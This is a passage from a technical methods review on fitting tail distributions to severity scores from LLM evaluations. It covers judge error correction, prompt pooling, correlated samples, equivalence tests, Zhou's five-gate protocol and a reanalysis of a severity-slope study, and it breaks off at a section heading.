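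Comparing two models is harder still, because a judge may make different errors on each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures judge quality with Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. When Fiedler corrected for judge errors by applying the error rates from one model's answers to both models, the comparison ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

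The same thing can happen with rare failures. Suppose a second model also fails once in 10,000 outputs, but its longer refusals cause 1.2 false alarms per 1,000 outputs instead of 1. Correcting its flagged rate with the first model's false-alarm rate gives 3.2 failures per 10,000, so the second model appears to fail about three times as often as the first.

Some alternative methods adjust the judge's average by its average error on a human-labelled sample. Lee and colleagues show that these methods become biased if failures are more common in the labelled sample than in the test set, as they usually are when evaluators seek out failures to label. The Rogan–Gladen formula avoids this bias if the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in both sets.

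### Why a corrected rate leaves the shape wrong

Let π be the true failure rate. The share of outputs that score above a level s is

P(S > s) = π × P(S > s, given a failure) + (1 − π) × P(S > s, given a harmless output).

The correction solves this equation for π at one cut-off. A tail fit uses the scores at all levels above the threshold, so correcting the shape would require the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at each of them. The highest levels matter most, but very few harmless outputs reach them, so the false-alarm rate is hardest to measure there.

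Suppose the 90 detected failures in the example have an exponential tail that starts at the flagging cut-off, with a mean excess of 1, and the 1,000 false alarms follow a power law with ξ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, like model B in the opening example. A GPD fitted to all 1,090 scores would have ξ close to 0.5. It would predict about eight outputs per million at 10 points or more above the cut-off, but detected failures would reach that level only about once in 250 million outputs. The rate correction subtracts 1,000 from the number of flagged outputs but doesn't identify which scores to remove from the fit.

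Evaluators can check for scorer errors by reading the extreme outputs. Reviewers should not know the scores or which model produced each text, and they should see the highest exceedances and a random sample of the rest. The evaluator can then refit the tail to the confirmed failures. If 8% of 1,500 exceedances are real, about 120 remain, and the standard error of ξ at ξ = 0 rises from 0.026 to 0.09. Reading removes false alarms but can't recover failures that scored below the threshold.

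When there are too many outputs to read, a second scorer can help. In one experiment, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) counted an output as a failure only when two different judges, each with its own prompt, agreed. If two scorers have the error rates from the example and make their errors independently, both will flag 81 of the 100 real failures in a million outputs and about one harmless output. The share of real failures among the flagged outputs then rises from 8% to 99%. But if the second scorer repeats a tenth of the first scorer's false alarms, the share is about 45%.

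Running the same judge again is a poor substitute for human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared error rates estimated from repeated judgements with those from human labels in 42 settings. Intervals that assumed the judgements were independent never contained the false-acceptance rate estimated from human labels. Intervals from a model that allowed for correlation between judgements contained it in 31 of the 42 settings.

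### How pooling light tails can produce a heavy one

A scorer that makes no errors can still give a misleading shape if the prompts differ. Suppose that, for each prompt, the amount y by which an output exceeds the threshold has an exponential tail:

P(Y > y, given λ) = e^(−λy).

The decay rate λ is the reciprocal of that prompt's mean excess. Now let λ vary among the exceedances according to a gamma distribution with shape k and rate b, whose density is b^k λ^(k−1) e^(−bλ)/Γ(k). Averaging over λ gives

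P(Y > y) = ∫ e^(−λy) × b^k λ^(k−1) e^(−bλ)/Γ(k) dλ = (b/(b + y))^k = (1 + y/b)^(−k).

This is exactly a GPD with ξ = 1/k and σ = b/k. The scores for each prompt have ξ = 0, but the pooled scores follow a power law. With k = 2 and b = 1, this is the tail of model B.

Even modest variation between prompts can raise the pooled ξ to 0.10, Zhou's margin for a meaningful difference between models. The standard deviation of a gamma distribution divided by its mean is 1/√k, so the pooled ξ, which is 1/k, is the square of this ratio. ξ therefore reaches 0.10 when the standard deviation of the decay rates is 32% of their mean.

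Neither a goodness-of-fit test nor a stability plot can detect this kind of pooling, because the pooled distribution is a GPD at every threshold. When the threshold rises by v, a larger share of the remaining exceedances comes from prompts with low decay rates. Among these exceedances, λ has a gamma distribution with the same k and a new rate of b + v, so ξ doesn't change. In model B's tail, the average decay rate falls from 2 at the threshold to 0.18 at 10 points above it.

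The pooled ξ correctly describes outputs from that mix of prompts. It becomes a false finding when an evaluator attributes it to the model's behaviour on each prompt or expects it to hold for a different mix.

### The tail of a pooled distribution

The gamma example depends on some prompts having decay rates arbitrarily close to zero. Pooling finitely many groups can't produce a positive limiting ξ if every group has a ξ of zero or below. If at least one group has a positive ξ, the pooled tail has the same ξ as the group with the largest ξ, however small that group's share.

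*On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (Haxholli and Lorenzi, 2023) extends this result to infinitely many groups. The paper studies the prediction errors of models trained on different random samples, but the theorem is general. Let group z have tail shape ξ_z, and let the pooled distribution have a limiting shape ξ. If ξ_z varies continuously with z and its largest value is positive, then ξ equals that largest value. If no ξ_z is positive, ξ is zero or negative.

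The theorem also requires a condition called stable cross-tail variability. For a group with positive ξ_z, write P(S > x) = x^(−1/ξ_z) × L_z(x), where L_z changes more slowly than any power of x. For every δ > 0, x^(−δ) × L_z(x) must stay below the same bound for all groups, beyond a severity level that is also the same for all groups. This prevents the power-law behaviour from starting at higher and higher severity levels across the groups.

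Haxholli and Lorenzi impose the same condition on P(S > x) itself for groups with ξ_z of zero or below. As printed, the condition excludes none of these groups, because a probability never exceeds 1. Their proof needs the stronger condition that, for every power c, x^c × P(S > x) stays below a bound shared by all the groups. Their counterexample, which pools exponential tails with decay rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, fails this stronger condition. Every group has ξ_z = 0, but the pooled mean is infinite, so the pooled ξ is at least 1.

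A real test set has a limited number of prompts, so pooled exponential tails eventually become exponential again, but an evaluator may not have enough data to see this. For any pool of exponential tails, the slope of the reciprocal hazard, which approximates the fitted ξ, is the variance of the remaining exceedances' decay rates divided by the square of their mean. Suppose half of 1,500 exceedances come from prompts with a mean excess of 1 and the other half from prompts with a mean excess of 3. The slope is 0.25 at the threshold, but it falls to 0.12 at 5 points above the threshold, where only about 150 exceedances remain, and to 0.005 at 10 points above, where about 27 remain.

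Pooling can also hide a heavy tail. Haxholli and Lorenzi mixed scores from two power laws, 20% with ξ = 1 and 80% with ξ = 0.5. In theory the pooled ξ is 1. The pooled estimate was poor with 5,000 points from each distribution and became accurate only with a sample of 50 million. When they estimated each shape separately and took the larger, 5,000 points were enough.

Taking the largest of several estimates biases the result upward, because it favours groups whose estimates are too high by chance. If 10 groups each had 150 exceedances and a true ξ of zero, the largest estimate would average about 0.13. Haxholli and Lorenzi reduce this bias by splitting each group's data, estimating ξ in each part and averaging the results before taking the maximum.

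### A tail of code and boilerplate

Zhou's second scorer gives a likely example of mixed text. Zhou used Qwen2.5-3B to score the same completions by their mean negative log-likelihood per token, which is high when the model assigns the text low probability. These scores have no upper limit, so the problems with the toxicity probabilities don't arise.

| Model | Mean score | Estimated ξ, q = 0.95 | 95% interval |
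|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.59 | −0.35 | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.97 | −0.12 | −0.20 to 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 0.02 | −0.14 to 0.08 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.18 |

The ξ intervals for Qwen and Mistral-Nemo are far apart and on opposite sides of zero. But the Anderson–Darling test rejected the GPD for every model at q = 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 (p ≤ 0.020), so neither ξ has its usual meaning. The intervals therefore don't show that Qwen's tail has an upper end or that Mistral-Nemo's is a power law. Most pairs of models also had means too different to count as equivalent. Qwen's mean may be low partly because the judge was scoring its own completions.

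Zhou then looked at the extreme outputs. One was a stub stating that no details were known, followed by an end-of-text marker. Another was a sentence about a newsletter that turned into JavaScript, and a third was a list of odd rules about fonts and punctuation. These texts are unusual, but not dangerous or especially bad. Zhou concludes that the tail mixes structurally different kinds of text and suggests using either a scorer for a single content type or a model with several tails. This is plausible, but three printed examples can't establish it, and Zhou did not fit the types separately. Length may matter too, since an average over few tokens varies more than an average over many.

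To check for a mixture, the evaluator should refit the tail within groups defined in advance, for example by topic, language, text format or length, using a separate high threshold for each group. With 1,500 exceedances split equally among five groups, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06 at ξ = 0. If the pooled ξ is clearly positive but every group's estimate is near zero, the heavy tail comes from mixing the groups. Similar positive estimates in every group are weaker evidence against a mixture, because prompts may still differ within each group. With one output per prompt, no test can distinguish the gamma mixture from a power law on every prompt, because both give the same distribution of scores.

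### Ten samples of one prompt

Repeated samples can show how prompts differ, but they are not independent. Outputs from the same prompt share its topic and wording, so if one is extreme, the others are more likely to be extreme too. Ten exceedances from one prompt therefore give less information about new prompts than ten from different prompts.

For an average of m values in which every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger than for m independent values by the factor

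1 + (m − 1)ρ,

called the design effect. In large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ behaves like an average of one contribution per exceedance. The formula then applies approximately, where m is the number of exceedances per contributing prompt and ρ is the correlation between their contributions. The table applies it to 1,500 exceedances, ten from each of 150 prompts, with ξ = 0.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent exceedances | Standard error of ξ | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
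|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,500 | 0.026 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 1,034 | 0.031 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 536 | 0.043 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 273 | 0.061 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 10 | 150 | 0.082 | 0.32 |

Zhou's toxicity comparison avoided this problem by sampling each prompt once. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), led by a different Zhou, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five attempts per problem under each of two prompts. Attempts at the same problem were highly correlated, with correlations ranging from 0.59 to 0.95 and a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

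At the median correlation, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4, so intervals calculated as if all attempts were independent should be about half as wide as they need to be. When measured, they were too narrow by a factor of 2.05. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable. Even an unlimited number of repeated attempts would have narrowed the median model's interval by at most 14% compared with a single attempt.

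These figures are for performance on new problems, and evaluators concerned with failures in deployment usually want to know about new prompts. If only the 99 problems matter, the naive intervals are about twice as wide as they should be, because they treat lasting differences between problems as random noise. The correlations also come from pass-or-fail results at a sampling temperature of 0.3. Higher temperatures would probably lower the correlations by making outputs more varied, and the correlation between contributions to a tail fit could be quite different.

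Other work finds the same excess agreement after allowing for each task's difficulty. If repeated attempts succeed independently with a fixed probability p, the number of successes in m attempts follows a binomial distribution. The beta-binomial distribution lets that probability vary around p, which multiplies the variance by the same factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) applied both distributions to a mathematics competition and a benchmark of agent tasks, and the beta-binomial fitted much better on each. The model rankings hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially understated their uncertainty.

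*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested how reliably AI systems rediscover known software vulnerabilities over repeated passes. The beta-binomial model predicted left-out results better than the binomial model by 155 units of log predictive density, with a standard error of 21. Both models already included each system's ability and each vulnerability's difficulty. One possible reason for the remaining correlation between passes is that a system may find a particular vulnerability easier or harder than its ability and the vulnerability's difficulty predict.

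Prompts with different wording can also belong to the same group. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) found that changing a prompt's wording or format without changing its meaning shifted the scores of five leading models of the time. An evaluator can reveal this variation by testing ten paraphrases of a request instead of sampling one wording ten times, but should treat the paraphrases as one group because they share the same request.

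The check is to resample by prompt. The evaluator draws N prompts at random with replacement from the original N, and includes all of a prompt's outputs each time it is drawn. The evaluator then recalculates the threshold and refits the GPD. Repeating this several thousand times gives an interval for ξ. When two models answered the same prompts, each resample should use the same draw for both. If the prompts come from a smaller number of templates or source documents, the evaluator should resample those instead. The study of AI reviewers resampled its 82 papers rather than the thousands of comparisons within them.

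This interval can still be unreliable if only a few prompts supply the exceedances. The evaluator should report how many prompts contribute exceedances and how many come from the prompt with the most. If resampling by prompt gives a much wider interval than resampling individual outputs, more samples of the same prompts will do little to narrow it, so the evaluator needs new prompts.

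## A five-gate protocol for checking a tail-shape claim

Zhou combined checks on sample size, GPD fit and threshold choice into one procedure to complete before reporting that two models with matching means and TVaRs differ in tail shape.

### The procedure

The inputs are both models' severity scores on the same scale, a threshold quantile q and a set of tolerances. Zhou set the tolerances below for log-odds scores. The first five steps are the "gates", and the check stops if a pair of models fails any of them.

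1. G1, equivalence of means. Calculate a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference in mean severity, using 10,000 resamples. Stop unless the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10.
2. G2, equivalence of TVaR. Do the same for TVaR 0.9. Stop unless the whole interval lies between −0.20 and 0.20.
3. G3, sample size. Count the exceedances. Stop if either model has fewer than 500.
4. G4, fit. Fit a GPD to each model's exceedances and apply the Anderson–Darling test. Stop if either p-value is 0.05 or lower.
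5. G5, threshold stability. Refit both models at q − 0.02 and q + 0.02. Stop if either model's estimate of ξ moves by 0.05 or more in either direction.
6. Comparison of shapes. Report a difference only if the two models' 95% bootstrap intervals for ξ do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

Zhou planned to run this at q = 0.95 and repeat it at 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 as a robustness check. If no pair passes, the evaluator drops the hypothesis for that scorer and set of prompts, which Zhou calls a "KILL".

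The procedure also depends on preregistration, which means fixing the hypotheses, sample size, tolerances and decision rules before collecting the data. Clinical researchers use it to avoid choosing, perhaps without noticing, the analysis with the most interesting result. Fitting a tail involves many such choices, and two scales, five thresholds and six pairs of models already allow 60 comparisons.

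### Why matching needs an equivalence test

An ordinary significance test can't show that two models match. It assumes no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption, so a high p-value may mean only that the sample was small. Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

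Suppose two models' log-odds scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 200 prompts per model, an observed difference of 0.20 between the means has a standard error of 0.15 and a p-value of 0.18. A significance test would pass the pair as "not different", but G1 excludes it because the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.49. With 30,000 prompts per model, an observed difference of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.012 and a p-value of 0.014. The significance test would exclude this pair, but G1 accepts it because the interval, 0.006 to 0.054, contains only differences that Zhou considers negligible.

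An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least some tolerance Δ. It usually consists of two one-sided tests. One tries to reject a true difference of Δ or more, and the other tries to reject one of −Δ or less. If both reject at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the difference lies inside the tolerance. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, this is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ, because each test uses 5% at one end. G1 and G2 use 95% intervals, so each one-sided test is at the 2.5% level and the gates are stricter than the convention.

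A comparison that uses both kinds of test can show that the models are equivalent, different, both, or neither. It shows both when a large sample detects a difference too small to matter. If it shows neither, Lakens calls the result undetermined.

Equivalence tests need large samples too. In the example, each model would need about 4,700 prompts for an 80% chance of passing G1, even if the true means were identical. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce this number, because the standard error of the difference shrinks when the scores are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, half as many prompts are enough if the analysis pairs the two scores for each prompt.

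The result depends on the tolerance, so the tolerance needs a justification. For the mean, Zhou argues that a shift of 0.10 in log-odds would raise a typical toxicity probability from 0.003 to about 0.0033, an increase well below the usual gaps between models. The tolerance for TVaR corresponds to a shift of about 22%, and Zhou made it wider because estimates of TVaR are noisier. This reason is weaker, because noise is grounds for using more prompts and doesn't affect how large a difference in TVaR would matter to someone choosing between the models. Tomek and colleagues advise setting the tolerance by the consequences of acting on the result. Lakens allows a tolerance based on what a study can detect, but only when no theoretical or practical one is available.

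### Why non-overlapping intervals are a strict test

The last step requires that the two 95% intervals for ξ do not overlap. This is much harder to pass than a 5% test of the gap between the two estimates. If the estimates have standard errors s₁ and s₂, their intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂). A 5% test, with independent estimates, requires a gap of 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²). When the standard errors are equal, the first cut-off is √2 times the second, so the gap must be at least 2.77 times its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0056.

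Simulations also show that checking whether two 95% intervals overlap is stricter than a 5% significance test. In one set of runs in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals for samples from the same population overlapped 99.46% of the time. Across nearly all the scenarios tested, 84% intervals came closest to reproducing a 5% test. 95% intervals that don't overlap therefore imply a significant difference, but *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on health surveys, warns that intervals can overlap even when the p-value is below 0.05.

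When the standard errors are similar, requiring non-overlapping intervals is strict enough to satisfy Zhou's planned correction for six pairs of models, but not strict enough to also correct for a search over five thresholds.

With 1,500 exceedances per model and ξ near zero, non-overlap requires an observed gap of about 0.101, nearly the same as the separate 0.10 requirement. Non-overlap is stricter with fewer exceedances, and the 0.10 margin is stricter with more. Meeting both requirements does not show that the true gap is larger than 0.10, because the margin applies only to the estimate. To support that claim, the lower end of an interval for the gap must be above 0.10. With 1,500 exceedances per model and a one-sided 5% test, that requires an observed gap of about 0.16.

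### The verdict on the four models

Zhou reports the final comparison for log-odds scores at q = 0.99. No pair passes.

| Pair | Means equivalent? | TVaR equivalent? | Gap in estimated ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Yes | 0.095 |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | No | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | No | 0.044 |
| Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-3B | No | No | 0.175 |
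| Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3.2-3B | No | No | 0.124 |
| Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3.1-8B | No | No | 0.080 |

Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B are comparable on both mean and TVaR, so the verdict on the hypothesis depends on that pair. Their gap of 0.095 is just below the 0.10 margin, and their intervals overlap. The Mistral-Nemo pairs are clearly mismatched, since their means and TVaRs differ by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 on the probability scale. The other two pairs are less clear, because their observed TVaR differences are small but the intervals extend beyond 0.20.

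Zhou checked whether the verdict depends on the tolerances. Doubling them admits those two pairs as well, and neither has a gap above 0.10. Halving them admits no pairs, so "no pair passes" is automatically true and adds no support to the verdict.

The 95% interval for the gap between Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B is about −0.06 to 0.25, so in Lakens's terms the comparison is undetermined. Zhou similarly concludes in the discussion of sensitivity that detecting no difference of 0.10 or more in the one comparable pair doesn't mean none exists. The stronger claim in the paper's summary, that tail shape adds no information beyond the mean and TVaR, would require an equivalence test on ξ itself. Showing with 80% power that two identical shapes near zero differ by less than 0.10 would take about 1,710 exceedances per model, or 171,000 prompts each at q = 0.99.

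### The test on synthetic data

Zhou tested whether the final step can detect a real difference by simulating exceedances from pairs of GPDs, one with ξ = 0 and the other with ξ between 0 and 0.20. Each combination of gap in ξ and sample size had 80 simulated pairs, with 200 to 3,000 exceedances per model.

| True gap in ξ | Share of pairs that passed |
|---|---|
| 0 | At most 4% at any sample size |
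| 0.05 | At most 9% at any sample size |
| 0.10 | Levels off near 46% |
| 0.15 | 79% with 1,000 exceedances, 90% with 1,500 |
| 0.20 | 61% with 500 exceedances, 94% with 1,000 |

A true gap of 0.10 passes less than half the time, however much data is collected, because about half of the estimates fall below the 0.10 threshold by chance. Zhou regards this as deliberate caution about gaps near the threshold and advises planning for effects about 1.5 times as large. For gaps of that size, near 0.15, the 30,000-prompt design has 80% power.

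These percentages are approximate because they come from only 80 pairs. A rate of 4% is three passes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 11%. In theory, requiring the intervals not to overlap should give a rate close to 0.6%. The excess may be chance, or it may arise because each interval uses only 80 bootstrap resamples, so the two or three most extreme resamples determine each end.

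The simulation covers only the last step. The data contain no scores below the threshold, so there is no mean or TVaR to match. They follow a GPD by construction, so the fit test has no misfit to detect. Zhou also left out the stability gate. The results therefore can't show how often the whole protocol would accept a real difference.

### Too few exceedances at the final threshold

At q = 0.99, 30,000 prompts leave about 300 exceedances per model. G3, the protocol's sample-size gate, requires 500, so every pair fails it in the final comparison. This matters for the verdict because Zhou's argument that a KILL is stronger than an ordinary non-significant result depends on that gate.

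With 300 exceedances, an ordinary two-sample test has 80% power only if the true gap is at least 2.8 × √(2/300), or about 0.23. Requiring non-overlap is stricter, since the observed gap must reach about 0.23 and the true gap must be about 0.30 for 80% power. All six observed gaps were below 0.18. A true gap of 0.10 would pass about 6% of the time. Zhou mentions 46% when discussing this comparison, but that figure comes from much larger simulated samples. The final comparison would therefore almost certainly have rejected the pair whether or not its true gap was 0.10.

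The stability gate can't be applied at q = 0.99 either. It compares the estimate at q with estimates at q − 0.02 and q + 0.02, but q can't exceed 1. At q = 0.98, the upper comparison would be at the maximum score, which no scores exceed. Zhou states that q = 0.99 satisfies the gate but doesn't explain how. Qwen would pass a comparison with q = 0.97 alone.

### A stability tolerance that ignores sampling error

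Estimates at different thresholds vary by chance even when the GPD holds exactly, so a stability check has to allow for this. Wadsworth (2014), in *Exploiting structure of maximum likelihood estimators for extreme value threshold selection*, derived how much they should vary. When one set of exceedances contains another, the covariance of the two estimates equals the variance of the estimate from the larger set. The variance of the change is therefore the difference between the two variances:

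Var(ξ̂_high − ξ̂_low) = (1 + ξ)² × (1/n_high − 1/n_low),

where n_high and n_low are the numbers of exceedances at the higher and lower thresholds. Changes over successive steps, such as from q = 0.95 to 0.97 and from 0.97 to 0.99, are also independent in large samples.

The formula gives the probability that G5 rejects a pair whose tails are perfectly stable. This example uses q = 0.97, where the apparent difference between Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B arose, and assumes ξ = 0, exact GPD tails and 30,000 prompts per model. The three thresholds leave 1,500, 900 and 300 exceedances for each model.

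| Comparison | Standard error of the change | 0.05 in standard errors | Chance that a stable model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.97 with q = 0.95 | √(1/900 − 1/1,500) = 0.021 | 2.37 | 98% |
| q = 0.97 with q = 0.99 | √(1/300 − 1/900) = 0.047 | 1.06 | 71% |

One model passes both comparisons with probability 0.98 × 0.71, or 0.70. If the two models' estimates are independent, both models pass with probability 0.70², or 0.49. G5 would therefore reject about half of truly stable pairs at this threshold. Reducing that share to 5% would take about 133,000 prompts per model.

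The tolerance works much better at the planned threshold of q = 0.95, where the neighbouring fits use 2,100 and 900 exceedances. It would reject only about 4% of stable pairs there. Zhou acknowledges that the tolerance is a heuristic with no theoretical basis.

The rejection at q = 0.97 was still reasonable, because Qwen failed the comparison with q = 0.95, which a stable model would fail less than 2% of the time.

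These figures also give a rough estimate of the whole protocol's power. Consider two models that match in mean and TVaR, follow GPDs exactly and differ in ξ by 0.15, with the lower ξ at zero. The fit test wrongly rejects 5% of good fits, so both models pass it about 90% of the time. At q = 0.95, the threshold for which Zhou designed the protocol, about 85% of such pairs pass the final step and about 94% pass the stability gate, so the overall pass rate is roughly 72%. At q = 0.97, the rates fall to 57% for the final step, 43% for the stability gate and about 22% overall. The protocol therefore has reasonable power at q = 0.95 but little at higher thresholds.

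### Scaling the stability test

The remedy is to divide each change by its standard error:

z = (ξ̂_high − ξ̂_low)/[(1 + ξ̂) × √(1/n_high − 1/n_low)],

where ξ̂ is the estimate at the lowest threshold. If the GPD holds, each z is approximately a standard normal variable. Two models with two steps each give four values, and all four stay within ±2.49 in 95% of stable pairs. In the example, this allows changes of 0.053 between q = 0.95 and q = 0.97 and 0.117 between q = 0.97 and q = 0.99.

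*Statistics of multivariate extremes under random censoring* (2026) uses a similar rule to select a threshold for a different kind of estimate. It adds exceedances until the estimate has moved by more than two estimated standard deviations from any earlier value. Wadsworth used the standardized changes to choose a threshold automatically, by testing whether their distribution shifts at some point. Belzile and Davison found this procedure fragile because its conclusion can change completely with the set of candidate thresholds, and the estimated variance of a change is often not positive. Using one value of ξ̂ for both terms, as in the formula above, avoids the second problem.

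The first problem is a reason to use only a few thresholds and to fix them in advance. In Wadsworth's simulations, the normal approximation was already unreliable with ten thresholds and 1,000 observations for the model that includes ξ. It is safer to set the cut-off by simulating samples from the GPD fitted at the lowest threshold, refitting the GPD to each sample at every threshold, and recording each sample's largest standardized change.

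A scaled test checks only whether the data contradict stability, so a small sample passes easily. This is the same fallacy that G1 and G2 avoid for means. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) explains that Wadsworth's automatic rule likewise selects the lowest candidate threshold when there is no evidence against the GPD. In the example, the scaled test would tolerate a change of 0.117 between q = 0.97 and q = 0.99, which is more than the difference between models that the evaluator wants to report.

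The evaluator should therefore also test the change for equivalence, by checking whether its 90% interval lies within a fixed tolerance. With 30,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.05, the change between q = 0.97 and q = 0.99 cannot pass, because the interval extends 0.078 on either side of the estimate. Showing stability there with 80% power would take about 228,000 prompts. Between q = 0.95 and q = 0.97, the interval extends only 0.035 on either side, so the change can pass.

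### Choices made after seeing the data

Zhou planned to run the main analysis on toxicity probabilities at q = 0.95 but switched to log-odds at q = 0.99 after seeing the fits. The paper discloses both changes and calls the choice of threshold post hoc. It also reports that no pair passes every gate at any of the five thresholds.

It is less clear when the tolerances were fixed. Zhou lists them in log-odds as part of the design fixed before the 30,000-prompt runs, although the planned main analysis was on the probability scale. Elsewhere Zhou says only that they were fixed before the pairwise comparisons were rerun. A dated public copy of the plan would settle such questions.

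Zhou argues that the changes make the negative verdict conservative because each one made a positive finding less likely. The results support this. On the probability scale at q = 0.95, Mistral-Nemo's interval for ξ was 1.12 to 1.30, and the other three models' intervals all ended below 1.07, so three pairs would have passed the final step if the earlier gates had not excluded them. Moving to q = 0.99 also more than doubled the standard errors. But "conservative" here means only that the study was unlikely to report a false difference. The same changes made it more likely to miss a real one, which may matter more to an evaluator worried about catastrophic outputs.

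Zhou also warns that the protocol might not prevent the same kind of revision in the other direction. An analyst whose result just missed significance could find a plausible fault in the scale, transform the scores, choose a new threshold and then pass, with a good reason for every step.

No real comparison has passed the protocol, as Zhou acknowledges. The evidence comes from four models, one set of prompts and two scorers, and the main analysis of each scorer failed the fit test. A protocol that rejected everything would have given the same results on these data. The rejections show that the gates can stop spurious findings, but not that they let real ones through.

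### A revised checklist

The following order keeps Zhou's gates but puts decisions about the scale, threshold and sample size first, when they can't depend on the result.

1. Use a pilot to choose the scale and the threshold, and exclude its prompts from the main analysis. Then publish a dated plan that gives the models, the scorer, the scale, one main threshold, two neighbouring thresholds for the stability test, the number of comparisons and the smallest difference in ξ worth reporting. Give a practical reason for each tolerance.

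2. Calculate the sample size at the main threshold. At ξ = 0, a direct 5% test with 80% power for a gap of 0.15 needs about 700 exceedances per model, which is 14,000 prompts at q = 0.95 or 70,000 at q = 0.99. Correcting for several comparisons requires more. If the plan is also to show that two shapes are equivalent within 0.10, use the larger figure of 1,710 exceedances.

3. Test the whole procedure on controls before comparing the models. For a negative control, run one model twice with different random seeds. For a positive control, copy its scores and replace those above the lowest threshold with draws from a GPD that has a ξ higher by the smallest difference of interest. Choose σ so that σ/(1 − ξ) stays the same, which leaves the expected mean and TVaR 0.9 unchanged if that threshold is at or above q = 0.90. Repeat this many times and record how often each control passes every step.

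4. Inspect the scores before fitting anything. Check for an upper limit, for rounding and for ties, and have reviewers who don't know the scores read the extreme outputs. Count how many different prompts supply the exceedances.

5. Test the means and TVaRs for equivalence, with 90% intervals for a conventional 5% test. Resample whole prompts and keep both models' outputs for each prompt together. Record a pair that is neither equivalent nor different as undetermined.

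6. Fit the GPD at the main threshold and test the fit. Plot the largest exceedances against the fitted curve as well, because a good overall fit can hide a poor one at the top. If the scores are rounded, round the simulated data used for the p-value in the same way.

7. Test threshold stability with the standardized changes, using a cut-off that accounts for the number of comparisons. Reject the pair if any change exceeds it. If none does, check whether the 90% interval for each change lies within the planned tolerance, and describe the shape as stable only if it does. Do the same for the gap between the models, since the claim is about the gap.

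8. Estimate the difference in ξ directly, with one bootstrap interval for the gap instead of two separate intervals. Correct for every pair and threshold examined. To claim that the gap exceeds a margin, require the whole interval to lie beyond it.

9. Report a difference, equivalence within the stated margin, or an undetermined result. Publish the estimates at all the planned thresholds with their intervals, alongside the mean, the TVaR and the outcome of every step. Label any analysis that departs from the plan as exploratory, and repeat it on new prompts before treating it as a finding.

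## The checks applied to a published finding on error severity

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), a larger study than Zhou's, reports that many pairs of models do differ in their tails, and it includes enough detail for others to check the claim. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and had language model judges score each answer for severity from 0 to 4 in half steps. A correct answer scores 0, a wrong year for a major event scores 2, and a largely invented answer, such as one describing a court case that never happened, scores 4.

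Wang summarizes each model's errors with a slope, b, borrowed from seismology. The Gutenberg–Richter law describes how the number of earthquakes N falls as the magnitude m rises:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm.

With b = 1, each further point of magnitude leaves a tenth as many events. With b = 0.5 it leaves about a third, so a smaller b means a heavier tail. Wang estimates b from the errors at or above a threshold u with a standard formula,

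b = 0.434/(average score − u + 0.25),

where 0.25 is half a scoring step.

Wang treats two models as matched if their error rates differ by less than 5 percentage points, and as different in severity if their 95% intervals for b do not overlap. Of the 210 possible pairs, 31 meet both conditions with the judges' scores, and 85 do with what Wang calls human-consensus scores. Wang concludes that evaluators should report b alongside the error rate. Wang set the study's success criteria in advance, with three pairs enough to meet this one, and reports that the study failed several others.

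### What the slope measures

The Gutenberg–Richter law describes an exponential tail, so fitting it fixes ξ at 0 for every model. The slope b sets the scale of that tail, σ = 0.434/b. A difference in b is therefore a difference in scale, not in tail shape (ξ).

The distinction matters less for earthquakes, because magnitude is a logarithm of the seismic moment, a physical measure of an earthquake's size. The moment follows a power law with exponent 2b/3 (Geffers, Main and Naylor, 2022, *Biases in estimating b-values from small earthquake catalogues*), so b does determine the shape of its tail. This reasoning doesn't carry over to severity scores, which aren't logarithms of any measured quantity.

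The slope b also has a single value only if the scores are exponentially distributed. Marzocchi, Spassiani and colleagues, in *How to be fooled searching for significant variations of the b-value*, advise estimating b only when the data show no clear evidence against an exponential distribution. Wang compared five families of curves, and the exponential fit best for only four of the 21 models. For the other 17, b probably depends on where the tail starts.

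### Recounting the 31 pairs

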